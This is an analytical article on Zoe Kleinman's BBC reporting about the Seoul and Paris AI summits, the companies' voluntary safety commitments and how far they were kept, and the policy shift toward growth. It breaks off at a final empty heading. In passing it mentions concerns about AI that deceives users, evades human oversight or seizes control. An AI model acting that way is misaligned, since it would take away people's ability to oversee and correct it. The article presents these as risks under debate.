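# Zoe Kleinman's reporting on the Seoul and Paris AI summits

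## The summits and Kleinman's articles about them

Governments and AI companies met at three international AI summits between November 2023 and February 2025, first at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul and Paris. Zoe Kleinman, the technology editor of BBC News, wrote about the last two. She became the first person to hold that post in September 2021, and covers technology for television, radio and the BBC's website. She once appeared on a panel organised by Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who later led the summits' scientific report.

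### Frontier AI, safety and voluntary promises

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write, translate or program on request. Frontier AI excludes narrower tools, such as software that spots signs of disease in a scan. Because models keep improving, one at the frontier in 2023 was well behind it by 2025.

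AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI, but people at the summits had very different harms in mind, so two politicians could both promise "safety" and mean almost entirely different things. *World leaders set to vie for AI domination at Paris summit*, the BBC's preview of the Paris meeting, called the subject "a rather broad church" that includes misinformation, discrimination, AI-controlled weapons and unstoppable computer viruses. Geoffrey Hinton, whom journalists often call a godfather of AI, regards all of those as short-term risks. He expects rival governments to unite against the danger of an AI that becomes more intelligent than humans and wants to seize control. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics expert whom Kleinman cited in *Scarlett Johansson's AI row has echoes of Silicon Valley's bad old days* (2024), sees the real problems as lost jobs and systems that cannot recognise skin colours.

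A voluntary commitment is a public promise, by a company or a state, that no law or regulator enforces. A company that breaks one may get bad press or lose favour with ministers, but it faces no fine or court order. Under a binding rule, such as the European Union's AI Act, somebody has the power to check compliance and punish breaches. Kleinman described the Act in the Johansson column as the first law of its kind, with tough penalties. In the same column, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research organisation, dismissed voluntary agreements as firms "marking their own homework". The declarations that governments sign at summits are also voluntary. They are political statements rather than treaties, so a country that ignores one breaks no law.

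### Bletchley, Seoul, Paris

The British government hosted the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In its main document, the Bletchley Declaration, the governments present agreed to identify shared AI safety risks and base their national policies on them, so that people could enjoy the technology's benefits. The gathering was small, with 29 governments and executives from a handful of companies. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister for science and technology, and signed the declaration, although the BBC later reported rumours that the hosts had kept Wu at a distance on national security grounds. The summit also led to an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which Bengio chaired.

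South Korea and the UK co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. National leaders met by video link, and ministers met in person. The Seoul Declaration called for safety, innovation and inclusivity, compatible national systems of AI governance, and a larger international network of AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of the UK's approach to AI regulation, China did not sign this declaration, and the summit's most significant result was the voluntary commitments it secured from major developers. Sixteen companies made these commitments, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A first draft of Bengio's report also came out around the time of the summit.

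France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The summit produced the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris declaration). *France's AI Action Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. According to the explainer, the high attendance made consensus much harder to reach but helped France pursue its aim of attracting investment to its own AI sector. China was again among the signatories. The United States did not sign, nor did the UK, which had started the series of summits fifteen months earlier. The series continued in New Delhi in February 2026, with Geneva to follow in 2027.

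### The articles

Copies of BBC articles appear in the corporation's news feed and on other websites, and many no longer carry the author's name. This makes it unclear how much of the BBC's summit coverage Kleinman wrote, and the answer differs from article to article.

The earliest article is the Johansson column, which the Fijian broadcaster FBC reposted from the BBC on 23 May 2024, the day after the Seoul summit closed. Johansson had said that she and her agent turned down a request to voice a new ChatGPT product, and that the product then sounded just like her anyway. OpenAI denied any intentional imitation. The dispute reminded Kleinman of "Move fast and break things", the motto Mark Zuckerberg coined some twenty years earlier. She then recounted OpenAI's origins as a non-profit, the profit-making arm it formed in 2019, and the board's sudden dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman,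 in late 2023. She discussed the summits after that and gave Seoul only a few sentences, noting that the word "safety" had gone from the title and that companies had promised to shelve products that failed certain safety thresholds.

The BBC published the column under InDepth, a brand it had just launched for what it described as "the best analysis and expertise from our top journalists". This format gives writers more room for their own views than the others the BBC used to cover these summits, and Kleinman used some of it. She wrote that the Johansson affair echoed an older Silicon Valley that would rather ask forgiveness than permission, and that companies kept shipping products while the experts debated the threat. But the harshest criticism of voluntary pledges comes from other people, so a quotation from the column may not represent Kleinman's own opinion. These critics include Strait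 and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, who said there was no guarantee that companies were sticking to their pledges. Kleinman ended more mildly, by asking whether the tech giants could be persuaded to wait for governments to catch up. The BBC's duty of impartiality is probably part of the reason.

A column also leaves little room for detail. Kleinman wrote that a group of tech bosses had signed a voluntary pledge at Bletchley, which readers could easily mistake for the Bletchley Declaration, an agreement among governments. She also mentioned a draft "UK government report" by 30 independent experts, which seems to be the first version of Bengio's report. Britain played a large part in producing that report, but it was an international document, and the difference matters because the purpose of the summits was to get countries to agree on the facts.

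Kleinman almost certainly wrote the column. It is in the first person, its page includes the line "Listen to Zoe read this article", and the one-line summary the BBC sent out with it, which survives on an unrelated blog, ends with "says Zoe Kleinman".

The case is weaker for the Paris preview, which appeared shortly before the summit opened on Monday 10 February 2025. Previews involve guesswork, and a writer shows judgment mainly in choosing what to put first. Kleinman began with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released an AI assistant that rivalled the American ones, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. The article treats the summit largely as a contest that DeepSeek had opened up. Its tone is personal. It includes a remark from a horse-racing fan and describes how Kleinman asked ChatGPT for the milestones in AI since Seoul and found DeepSeek missing from the list. But Kleinman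 also noted that the story of a small challenger beating giants needed a closer look, since DeepSeek had built on American chips and on open-source work from Meta.

In her preview of the Paris summit, Kleinman expected China to be among the "guests of honour". She passed on reports that Ding Xuexiang, a close ally of President Xi Jinping, would lead the delegation, and talk that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, might also come. The general expectation was sound, but the names were wrong. Shang, Dong and colleagues reported in the Chinese newspaper Global Times (*中方派出高级别代表团,DeepSeek让同行看到新希望,巴黎AI峰会热议“中国成功”*) that Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing led the delegation, which was of much higher rank than the one in 2023, and that Liang was invited but did not attend. The preview's figure of 80 countries was also too low, as the count was more than 100. These are not serious faults in a preview, but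 they make the article better evidence of what a well-placed BBC journalist expected in early February than of what happened in Paris.

That journalist was very likely Kleinman, since a first-person preview of an AI summit is the kind of article a technology editor writes. But the copy in the BBC's feed has no byline, and no independent citation identifies the writer. Until one does, it is safest to attribute the article's judgments, including "broad church", to the BBC.

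Her byline is still on a smaller news report from the eve of the summit. *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* describes a discussion between Bengio and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who was by then an academic at Tsinghua University. Bengio's finished report had come out on 29 January, with 96 experts as co-authors. Fu thanked him for the "very, very long" document, said the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages, and admitted she had not finished it. She then teased him about the name of the AI Safety Institute, saying that China had chosen to call its equivalent the AI Development and Safety Network to stress collaboration.

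Behind the jokes, Fu and Bengio disagreed about the safety of open-source AI, whose workings anyone can inspect and improve. Fu argued that it was the most effective protection against harm because more people could find and fix faults, and said that the big companies' secrecy made people nervous. Bengio answered that openness also lets criminals misuse the technology, but granted that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek, which used open-source architecture, than in ChatGPT, whose code OpenAI had not shared. Fu also regretted that US-China relations were worsening just as the science was advancing, which hurt efforts to manage the risks together.

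A news report gives its writer much less freedom than a column. The opinions here belong to the speakers, and the writer's judgment shows in the verbs, in the decision to open with Fu's joke rather than the quarrel over open source, and in one sentence that treats the exchange as a symbol of political jostling in an AI arms race. The evidence that Kleinman wrote the report comes from *Paris AI Summit* (2025), a translated version on an anonymous blog, which names Zoe Kleinman, BBC Technology Editor, as the author. The blog is a poor source, but its text follows the BBC's English report nearly paragraph for paragraph and keeps the BBC's style of picture captions, so the byline is probably genuine. However, the translation reverses Bengio's concession, describing DeepSeek as "more vulnerable to problems" than ChatGPT, so quotations should come from the English report.

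The best-known item in the set is "UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration", which the BBC published on 11 February 2025, the day the summit ended. It is also a news report, covering the two governments' decision and the reasons they gave. An early version included a short analysis of the speech by the US vice-president, JD Vance. News organisations use such passages to let a specialist interpret an event separately from the account of what happened. They allow more judgment than the surrounding report, but less space for argument than a column. Shang and colleagues summarised the analysis for Chinese readers the same day. In their summary, the assembled leaders grew visibly grimmer as Vance spoke, and the scene was a powerful symbol of an international community breaking up over AI.

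They credited it to a BBC reporter in Paris and gave no name. Kleinman is the obvious candidate, since explaining technology summits in a few paragraphs is a central part of her job, but other BBC journalists could have written it. No byline or citation ties the news report or the analysis to her, so both can be attributed only to the BBC.

The record of Kleinman's Seoul coverage is even thinner. No news report of hers on the company pledges has turned up, nor has any broadcast item or social-media post from either summit. This is weak evidence of how much she covered at the time, because she works as much in television and radio as in print, and broadcasts leave fewer traces than web pages. The Johansson column is the only piece on Seoul that is certainly hers. It has no dateline and describes no scene at the summit, so she could have written all of it in London.

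## What the companies promised in Seoul

In her May 2024 column, Kleinman mainly discussed whether the public can trust AI companies to restrain themselves. She granted that the companies had "largely played ball on paper", since they had made promises at both Bletchley and Seoul. But the promises were voluntary, and the companies kept releasing products. No official, independent body checked what they did, and regulation moved much more slowly than the technology. If she was right, the public in 2024 mostly had to take the companies' word for what they were doing.

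### The column's evidence

The Johansson dispute, which Kleinman opened with, is the weakest evidence for this. It was about consent and imitation, but the Seoul promises were about severe risks such as biological weapons, so a company could have kept every promise and still copied an actor's voice. And the dispute reflects badly on OpenAI only if Johansson was right.

Jan Leike's resignation bears more directly on safety. Leike, a senior safety specialist at OpenAI, wrote on X that his department had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Unlike the column's other critics, he had seen the company from the inside. But people who leave unhappy tell one side of the story, and Kleinman noted that OpenAI still had other safety teams and a ten-point safety process.

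To show that products kept shipping, Kleinman listed the launches of the previous few days: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Project Astra and Microsoft's Copilot+. The AI Safety Institute declined to say whether it had tested them. This is weak evidence, because the institute may have tested them and promised not to say so. A late or broken promise by developers would have supported the argument better. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the institute test their models before release, and Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so.

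The two experts in the column did not quite agree. Strait thought voluntary agreements were no replacement for binding, enforceable rules. Hall wanted to hold AI companies to account the way governments do with drug companies, but she also warned against rushing into law, because it is hard to find global principles that everyone accepts. Strait's complaint about homework in effect held the government to its own standard. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had used the same image at Bletchley, where Rappler quoted him as saying of AI companies, "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework".

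In the longer version of the column, on the Fijian site, Kleinman suggested that tech leaders might become less amenable once voluntary agreements grew more enforceable. When the UK government sought the power to pause security features that could compromise national security, Apple called it an "unprecedented overreach" and threatened to remove services from Britain. The legislation went through and Apple stayed. This example, which the version in the BBC's feed omits, is probably the best argument for binding rules in either version, since a common worry about strict rules is that they drive companies away.

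### The text of the commitments

The sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the official text. The main promise was that each company would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, explaining how it measures severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. Each framework had to set risk thresholds, the levels at which the company would consider a risk intolerable unless it reduced it. If a model reached a threshold, the company would follow a process it had written in advance,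 and would continue only if it judged that the remaining risk was below the threshold. If no safeguard could reduce the risk enough, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That promise is strong because it covers development as well as release. An unreleased model can still do damage if somebody steals it or the company uses it carelessly.

The rest of the text leaves companies a lot of leeway. They would take advice on their thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate". They could withhold information from the public if sharing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but they still had to share the details privately with trusted bodies. They had to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing their risks, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply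 by saying so. They could also change their approach later if they announced the change and gave reasons. The text doesn't name anyone to decide whether a company has kept its word.

### How a threshold would stop a release

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is a useful example because its thresholds are fairly specific. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the wording. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known threat. The help is measured against what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021.

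Suppose OpenAI wants to sell access to a new model. Staff first measure how much the model helps, perhaps by giving planning tasks to two groups of novices, only one of which can use it. If the group with the model does hardly any better, the model is below the "High" threshold and the release goes ahead. If that group does much better, the model counts as High, and OpenAI's rule is to hold it back until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. Engineers might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or add filters that block them, and staff would then test again. If the safeguards work, the model goes on sale even though it still has the dangerous ability. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards for these even during development.

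OpenAI makes every decision in this chain. It wrote the thresholds, which rest on an account of possible harms approved by an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leadership can override that committee, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks. The wording of the thresholds also leaves room for judgment. As METR noted, OpenAI has described models such as deep research, before it added safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. OpenAI decides whether such a model has crossed the threshold, usually when a product launch depends on the decision.

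### Checking the column against the documents

Each company was to set its own safety thresholds and publish them by the Paris summit. Kleinman wrote that the thresholds "will not be set until the next gathering in 2025", as if companies and governments would agree common limits there. Some companies already had thresholds. In the UK government's official announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, an OpenAI executive pointed to the framework the company had adopted the year before.

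The mistake is easy to understand, because governments announced a separate plan for thresholds a day later. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for discussion before Paris. These concerned models that could, for instance, help somebody obtain chemical weapons or evade human oversight. The two plans had the same deadline and similar wording. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* put the companies' promises under the heading "AI Risk Thresholds to Be Decided in France". In the longer version, Kleinman correctly reported that 27 countries had signed the concluding statement and that China had attended but not signed.

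The pledge that "a group of tech bosses" signed at Bletchley is harder to find. The nearest document is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several other companies alongside governments. But this is a chair's statement, the host's summary of what a meeting agreed, and it has no signatures. It covers cooperation on testing new models before and after release, which is narrower than the pledge Kleinman described, to make safe products that maximise the benefits of AI. Other journalists also wrote of signatures. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* did so too, but it at least mentioned the testing. Kleinman's description left out the testing, which was the one concrete thing the companies had agreed to and which they were slow to do.

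The UK government's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* had 75 contributors, not the 30 in Kleinman's account. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated its advisory panel.

Kleinman also applied the phrase "no evidence yet", in quotation marks, to both biological weapons and sophisticated cyber attacks. The report's executive summary is more qualified. The experts found "no strong evidence" that current systems posed the biological weapons risk, and elsewhere they described the few studies as mixed. They found no "substantial evidence" that AI could automate sophisticated hacking tasks. Researchers had barely looked, and no study had yet tested whether AI helps with practical laboratory work, but the column could give readers the impression that a thorough search had found nothing. Her other quotation, that the plausibility of losing control of AI was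 "highly contentious", is accurate, although the experts broadly agreed that the systems of 2024 could not pose that risk.

The finding on hacking is now badly out of date. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and written working attacks for them without human guidance. The companies' frameworks set thresholds for abilities of this kind, so the quality of the frameworks matters much more now than when Kleinman wrote.

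### The case for voluntary promises

Voluntary promises have the obvious advantage of speed. The companies signed about six months after Bletchley and had less than nine months to publish their frameworks, which would be very quick for legislation. Voluntary promises can also cover companies in different countries. Zhipu.ai and the two Emirati signatories accepted the same text as OpenAI and Google, and no single parliament could have bound them all. China's government did not join the 27-country statement, so on paper Zhipu.ai went further than its own government.

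Several supporters saw the promises as a step toward law. In the UK government's announcement, Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to speed up shared standards and help the public judge individual companies. Bengio welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to follow. His reservation is notable because it appeared in a government press release, which was unlikely to quote critics.

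None of this answers Strait's objection. In the OpenAI example, the company designs the test, runs it and judges the result, and it loses money if its model fails. When Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". Garfinkel's answer would have been better. He argues that once a company publishes its framework, other people can assess its work too. Several groups have since done so.

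### What the companies delivered

Three days before the Paris summit, Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai also signed (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of companies to twenty. Shortly after the summit, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, graded the original sixteen. It found that ten had not fully kept the promise, gave six of them an F, and awarded its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, breaks down the same results as six companies that met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short.

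By December 2025 twelve of the twenty companies had published frameworks, by METR's count. Ten were original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two were Magic and Nvidia. The Midas Project's February results also imply that ten companies had complied at least partly, so these ten had probably all published something by the deadline or very soon after. More than half of the twelve frameworks were not published until 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

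Eight signatories had not published what they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that all three Chinese signatories are among the eight. Their failure to publish is serious because Chinese participation was a large part of the case for voluntary promises.

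Some of the published frameworks left out elements that the Seoul text required. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework had none of the three. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting a release but not development, although they had promised both.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed review, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that a young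 industry will naturally do badly against nuclear power. But they calculated that a company which copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most of the companies could do far better by using practices that already exist.

These scores rate what companies wrote. It is harder to establish what they do, and the column has held up well on this point. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. By then, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

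The Future of Life Institute grades companies on much more than their frameworks, including current harms and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), and it had the same grade a year later. Seven of the nine companies in the July 2026 index had signed in Seoul:

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework |
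|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| Mistral AI | F | F |

Z.ai and Mistral still had no published framework more than two years after they promised one. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, a condition that isn't in the Seoul text. The text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, so they can argue that they still comply, but agreeing to stop only if rivals stop is a much weaker commitment than the one they signed.

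Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. That may be a fair criticism of some of the grades, but it does not explain why Mistral has published no framework.

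### From promise to law

Bengio's regulatory measures are now partly in place. The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a provider can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, and signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code requires measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It does not bind companies that choose another way to comply with the Act.

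California's law, SB 53, is more direct. Large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with a framework, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes part of the Seoul promise a legal duty for those companies. They still set their own thresholds, however, and Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. Violations will be hard to prove when a company's framework uses wording such as "may consider".

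## From safety to opportunity

By the time these laws took effect, the summits had changed subject. The governments at Bletchley met to prevent harm, and discussed what advanced models might do, who should test them and what companies owed the public. When a summit starts instead from the benefits a country could miss, ministers discuss how to attract data centres, get hospitals and small firms using AI, and keep up with rivals, and they judge the meeting by the investment it brings in.

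A government can want both safety and growth, and most say they do, but the two aims call for different attitudes to rivals and companies. A minister worried about harm sees a dangerous model as everyone's problem, wherever it was built, and thinks the companies need watching. One who wants growth sees a rival's progress as a reason to hurry and the companies as investors to win over.

### The missing word in Seoul

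Kleinman recorded an early sign of the change in May 2024, writing that the word "safety" was missing from the summit's title when it reconvened in Seoul. The AI Safety Summit had become the AI Seoul Summit, and the word did not return in the titles of the next two, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

But the title is poor evidence about the Seoul meeting itself. According to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), discussions would "focus on AI safety" and address what the most advanced models might be able to do. Safety came first among three priorities, followed by innovation and inclusivity, meaning a fair sharing of AI's benefits. The organisers also planned to invite a few industry leaders to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley promises.

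Kleinman put the remark immediately between the scientists' doubts about biological weapons and loss of control and Chowdhury's view that the real problems are more ordinary. Readers could easily conclude that governments were backing away from the frightening scenarios. The Seoul agenda does not support that conclusion, since those scenarios are about the most advanced models. Kleinman did not claim that Seoul had abandoned safety, and she reported the companies' new promises in the same column.

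The remark is more accurate as a forecast. CSIS dates the main shift to Paris. It also points to that summit's title, taking "action" to mean the adoption of AI, though by then there was much more evidence of the shift than a title.

### The race in the Paris preview

The BBC preview of the Paris summit is mostly about the AI race. Until January 2025, the American lead seemed to rest on money and chips that few others could match. DeepSeek's reportedly cheap assistant suggested that others could compete. Kleinman recalled a racing fan's remark that the night before a big race, "everyone's a winner". The remark also applies to summits, because it is easy to be hopeful before the competition begins.

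Several people in the preview had such hopes. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge saw "a vacuum for global leadership on AI". Wendy Hall, whom Kleinman had quoted in the Johansson column, said DeepSeek had made everybody realise that China was a serious competitor and that other countries did not have to go along with the big West Coast companies. One of President Emmanuel Macron's officials called the summit a "wake up call" for France and Europe. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, was due to attend after missing the earlier summits. Kleinman interpreted the strength of the American delegation, which included Vance, Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai, as a sign of defensiveness.

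China was expected to be a guest of honour, which fits this story, although Kleinman did not give DeepSeek's success as the reason.

The preview also reports OpenAI's complaint that rivals were using its work to advance their own. Kleinman's contacts in the creative industries found this funny, since OpenAI's products readily imitate individual artists. Johansson had accused the company of much the same thing nine months earlier.

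DeepSeek may get too much of the credit for the shift from safety to opportunity. Rob Reich, a Stanford scholar who took part in the summit week, named three causes in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025): DeepSeek, France's wish to prove that Europe could do more than regulate American companies, and the success of the open-source movement. France must also have settled the summit's name and themes well before DeepSeek's assistant appeared, which was only weeks before the opening. DeepSeek probably sharpened an existing change and gave journalists a better story.

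### Hinton, Tegmark and the "broad church"

The preview mentions safety near the end, as one more theme "worth keeping an eye on". The writer says some people felt that Bletchley had pushed the subject too hard and "terrified people with dark talk of existential threats", meaning threats to humanity's survival. The preview doesn't name these people, but Tasioulas, Cofone and Green took a similar view in *The Paris AI Summit*. They welcomed the move away from Bletchley's language of existential threats, though for a different reason. They wanted more attention to human rights, inclusivity and the future of work.

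"Broad church" is a British expression for a group whose members believe very different things. It describes AI safety well, because a government can drop one part of the subject and keep the rest, as Britain did a few days after the summit.

Hinton doubted that misinformation, bias or AI-controlled weapons would produce strong international collaboration in the long term. The preview does not give his reason, but a likely one is that states can gain from weapons and propaganda that hurt their rivals. But an AI that seized control would leave every government worse off, including authoritarian ones. "The Chinese would much rather the Chinese Communist Party ran the show than AI," he said. As a precedent, he cited the Cold War, when the US and Russia "just about succeeded" in working together to prevent nuclear war. He saw no hope of stopping AI development, so he thought the aim had to be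 making it safe.

The weak point in this argument is that a danger can unite leaders only if they believe in it. Everyone knew what a nuclear bomb could do, whereas in early 2025 experts still disagreed about whether AI could ever escape human control. Leaders may also fear losing the race more than they fear the technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shares much of Hinton's concern about models that deceive their users and pursue goals nobody intended. Yet in a statement after the Paris summit, Amodei gave priority to democracies leading in AI and stopping authoritarian countries from using it for military dominance. That would be hard to combine with the partnership Hinton had in mind.

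Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, gave the preview's other stark warning. He saw a choice between AI tools that help people and an uncontrollable artificial general intelligence (AGI) that replaces them. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most mental tasks, and Tegmark thought the world was closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. He hoped the summit would push for binding safety standards "like we have in every other critical industry". This would have been a big step, because nothing from Bletchley or Seoul had legal force. It was also very unlikely. Rojas (2025) had reported in Fortune on 4 February that no binding mechanism was planned for the time being. The preview left this out, so readers could not tell how unlikely binding standards were.

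### What happened in Paris

The preview was mostly right about who would come. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* reported that Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, stayed away and that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was in Paris. The writer had also predicted that Elon Musk, who was not on the guest list, would have something to say. Musk made a bid for OpenAI hours before the leaders' formal talks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World leaders seek elusive AI common ground at Paris summit* (2025).

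*World leaders, CEOs and scientists from over 100 countries are meeting* (Corbet and Madhani, 2025) named China's Zhang Guoqing alongside Vance as a high-profile guest. But India had the more prominent role, because Modi co-hosted the summit. The preview mentioned only that he would attend.

Europe backed its bid to compete in AI with large investment pledges. France announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion over the next few years. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, added €50 billion of public money to €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged. Because these were promises, mostly from the private sector, they are better evidence of what the hosts wanted from the summit than of what Europe would build.

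The atmosphere had changed too. Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, described an event more like a tech fair than the earlier summits had been, with fancy corporate side events and a DJ to close the first day. Hersey (2025), in *Paris AI Summit sees shift in focus to growth over safety*, reported that competition for investment shaped the talks and saw a "stark downgrading" of the earlier concerns.

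Kleinman had judged that safety had not fallen off the agenda entirely, which was true, but only just. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, the organisers put discussion of Bengio's report in a back room, and the opening address treated existential risk as science fiction. The speaker was probably Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who gave the opening keynote and has urged governments to lead with "science, not science fiction". Much of the serious discussion took place at some 100 side events, where CSIS described Bengio as "omnipresent" and reported several sessions on loss of human control. Many companies had written the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, but none presented one at the summit. They used the stage to show new products instead.

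Tegmark did not get the binding standards he wanted. In a statement that Davies quoted, he called the declaration weak and its "appeasing words" a step backwards.

### Vance's speech and the BBC's analysis

Vance opened his speech on 11 February by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". Kleinman had noticed the same change of title in Seoul. Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), covers about fifteen minutes, in which Vance made four main points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", too much regulation could kill the industry, American AI would be free of ideological bias, and it would create jobs rather than replace workers.

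Vance argued that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but only if innovators take risks, which heavy rules discourage. He also argued that rules favour big companies over small ones, since start-ups struggle to pay the legal costs of complying. When a dominant company asks for safety rules, he said, politicians should consider whether the public or the company would benefit.

The second part is a fair question to ask of any lobbyist. But Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, pointed out in *Emergency blog post* that big companies are not the only ones giving warnings. He added that company bosses had little incentive to warn about catastrophic risks under the Trump administration, but were still doing so.

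The unsigned analysis in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* (2025) reports that many of the dignitaries "sat increasingly stone-faced" as Vance bluntly set out the American position, which they clearly did not want to hear. It calls the speech an unmistakable display of strength. While Europe and Britain talked about safety, the American focus was "very much drill, baby, drill", a slogan Donald Trump had used for oil and gas. The analysis concludes that the scene showed how fragmented the global community was becoming as each country pursued its own AI agenda.

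The analysis describes Vance's tone fairly, and he did dismiss "hand-wringing about safety". But it omits that, near the end of the speech, he said he did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window", and added that "focus matters". He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. This encouraged Brundage, who suggested that security might be "the new safety", a cause that both American parties could support. The analysis is only a few paragraphs long and couldn't include everything, but leaving this out made Vance sound more absolute than he was.

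It also exaggerated the difference between the two sides of the Atlantic. The writer called safety one of the summit's main themes, but CSIS found that it had almost disappeared from the official documents and that the leaders played it down in their speeches. Macron defended the need for rules, but he also said that Europe would "simplify" its approach and "resynchronize with the rest of the world", as DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reported. The day before Vance spoke, Macron had used "plug, baby, plug", an adaptation of Trump's slogan, to advertise French electricity.

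If the audience was stony-faced, Vance's preference for opportunity was probably not the main reason. He attacked the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He also warned countries against partnerships with authoritarian regimes while China's vice-premier was a guest at the summit, and he left before von der Leyen spoke. The analysis was right about fragmentation, but the leaders were divided more over whose companies and laws would prevail than over whether to pursue growth.

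### Whether opportunity replaced safety

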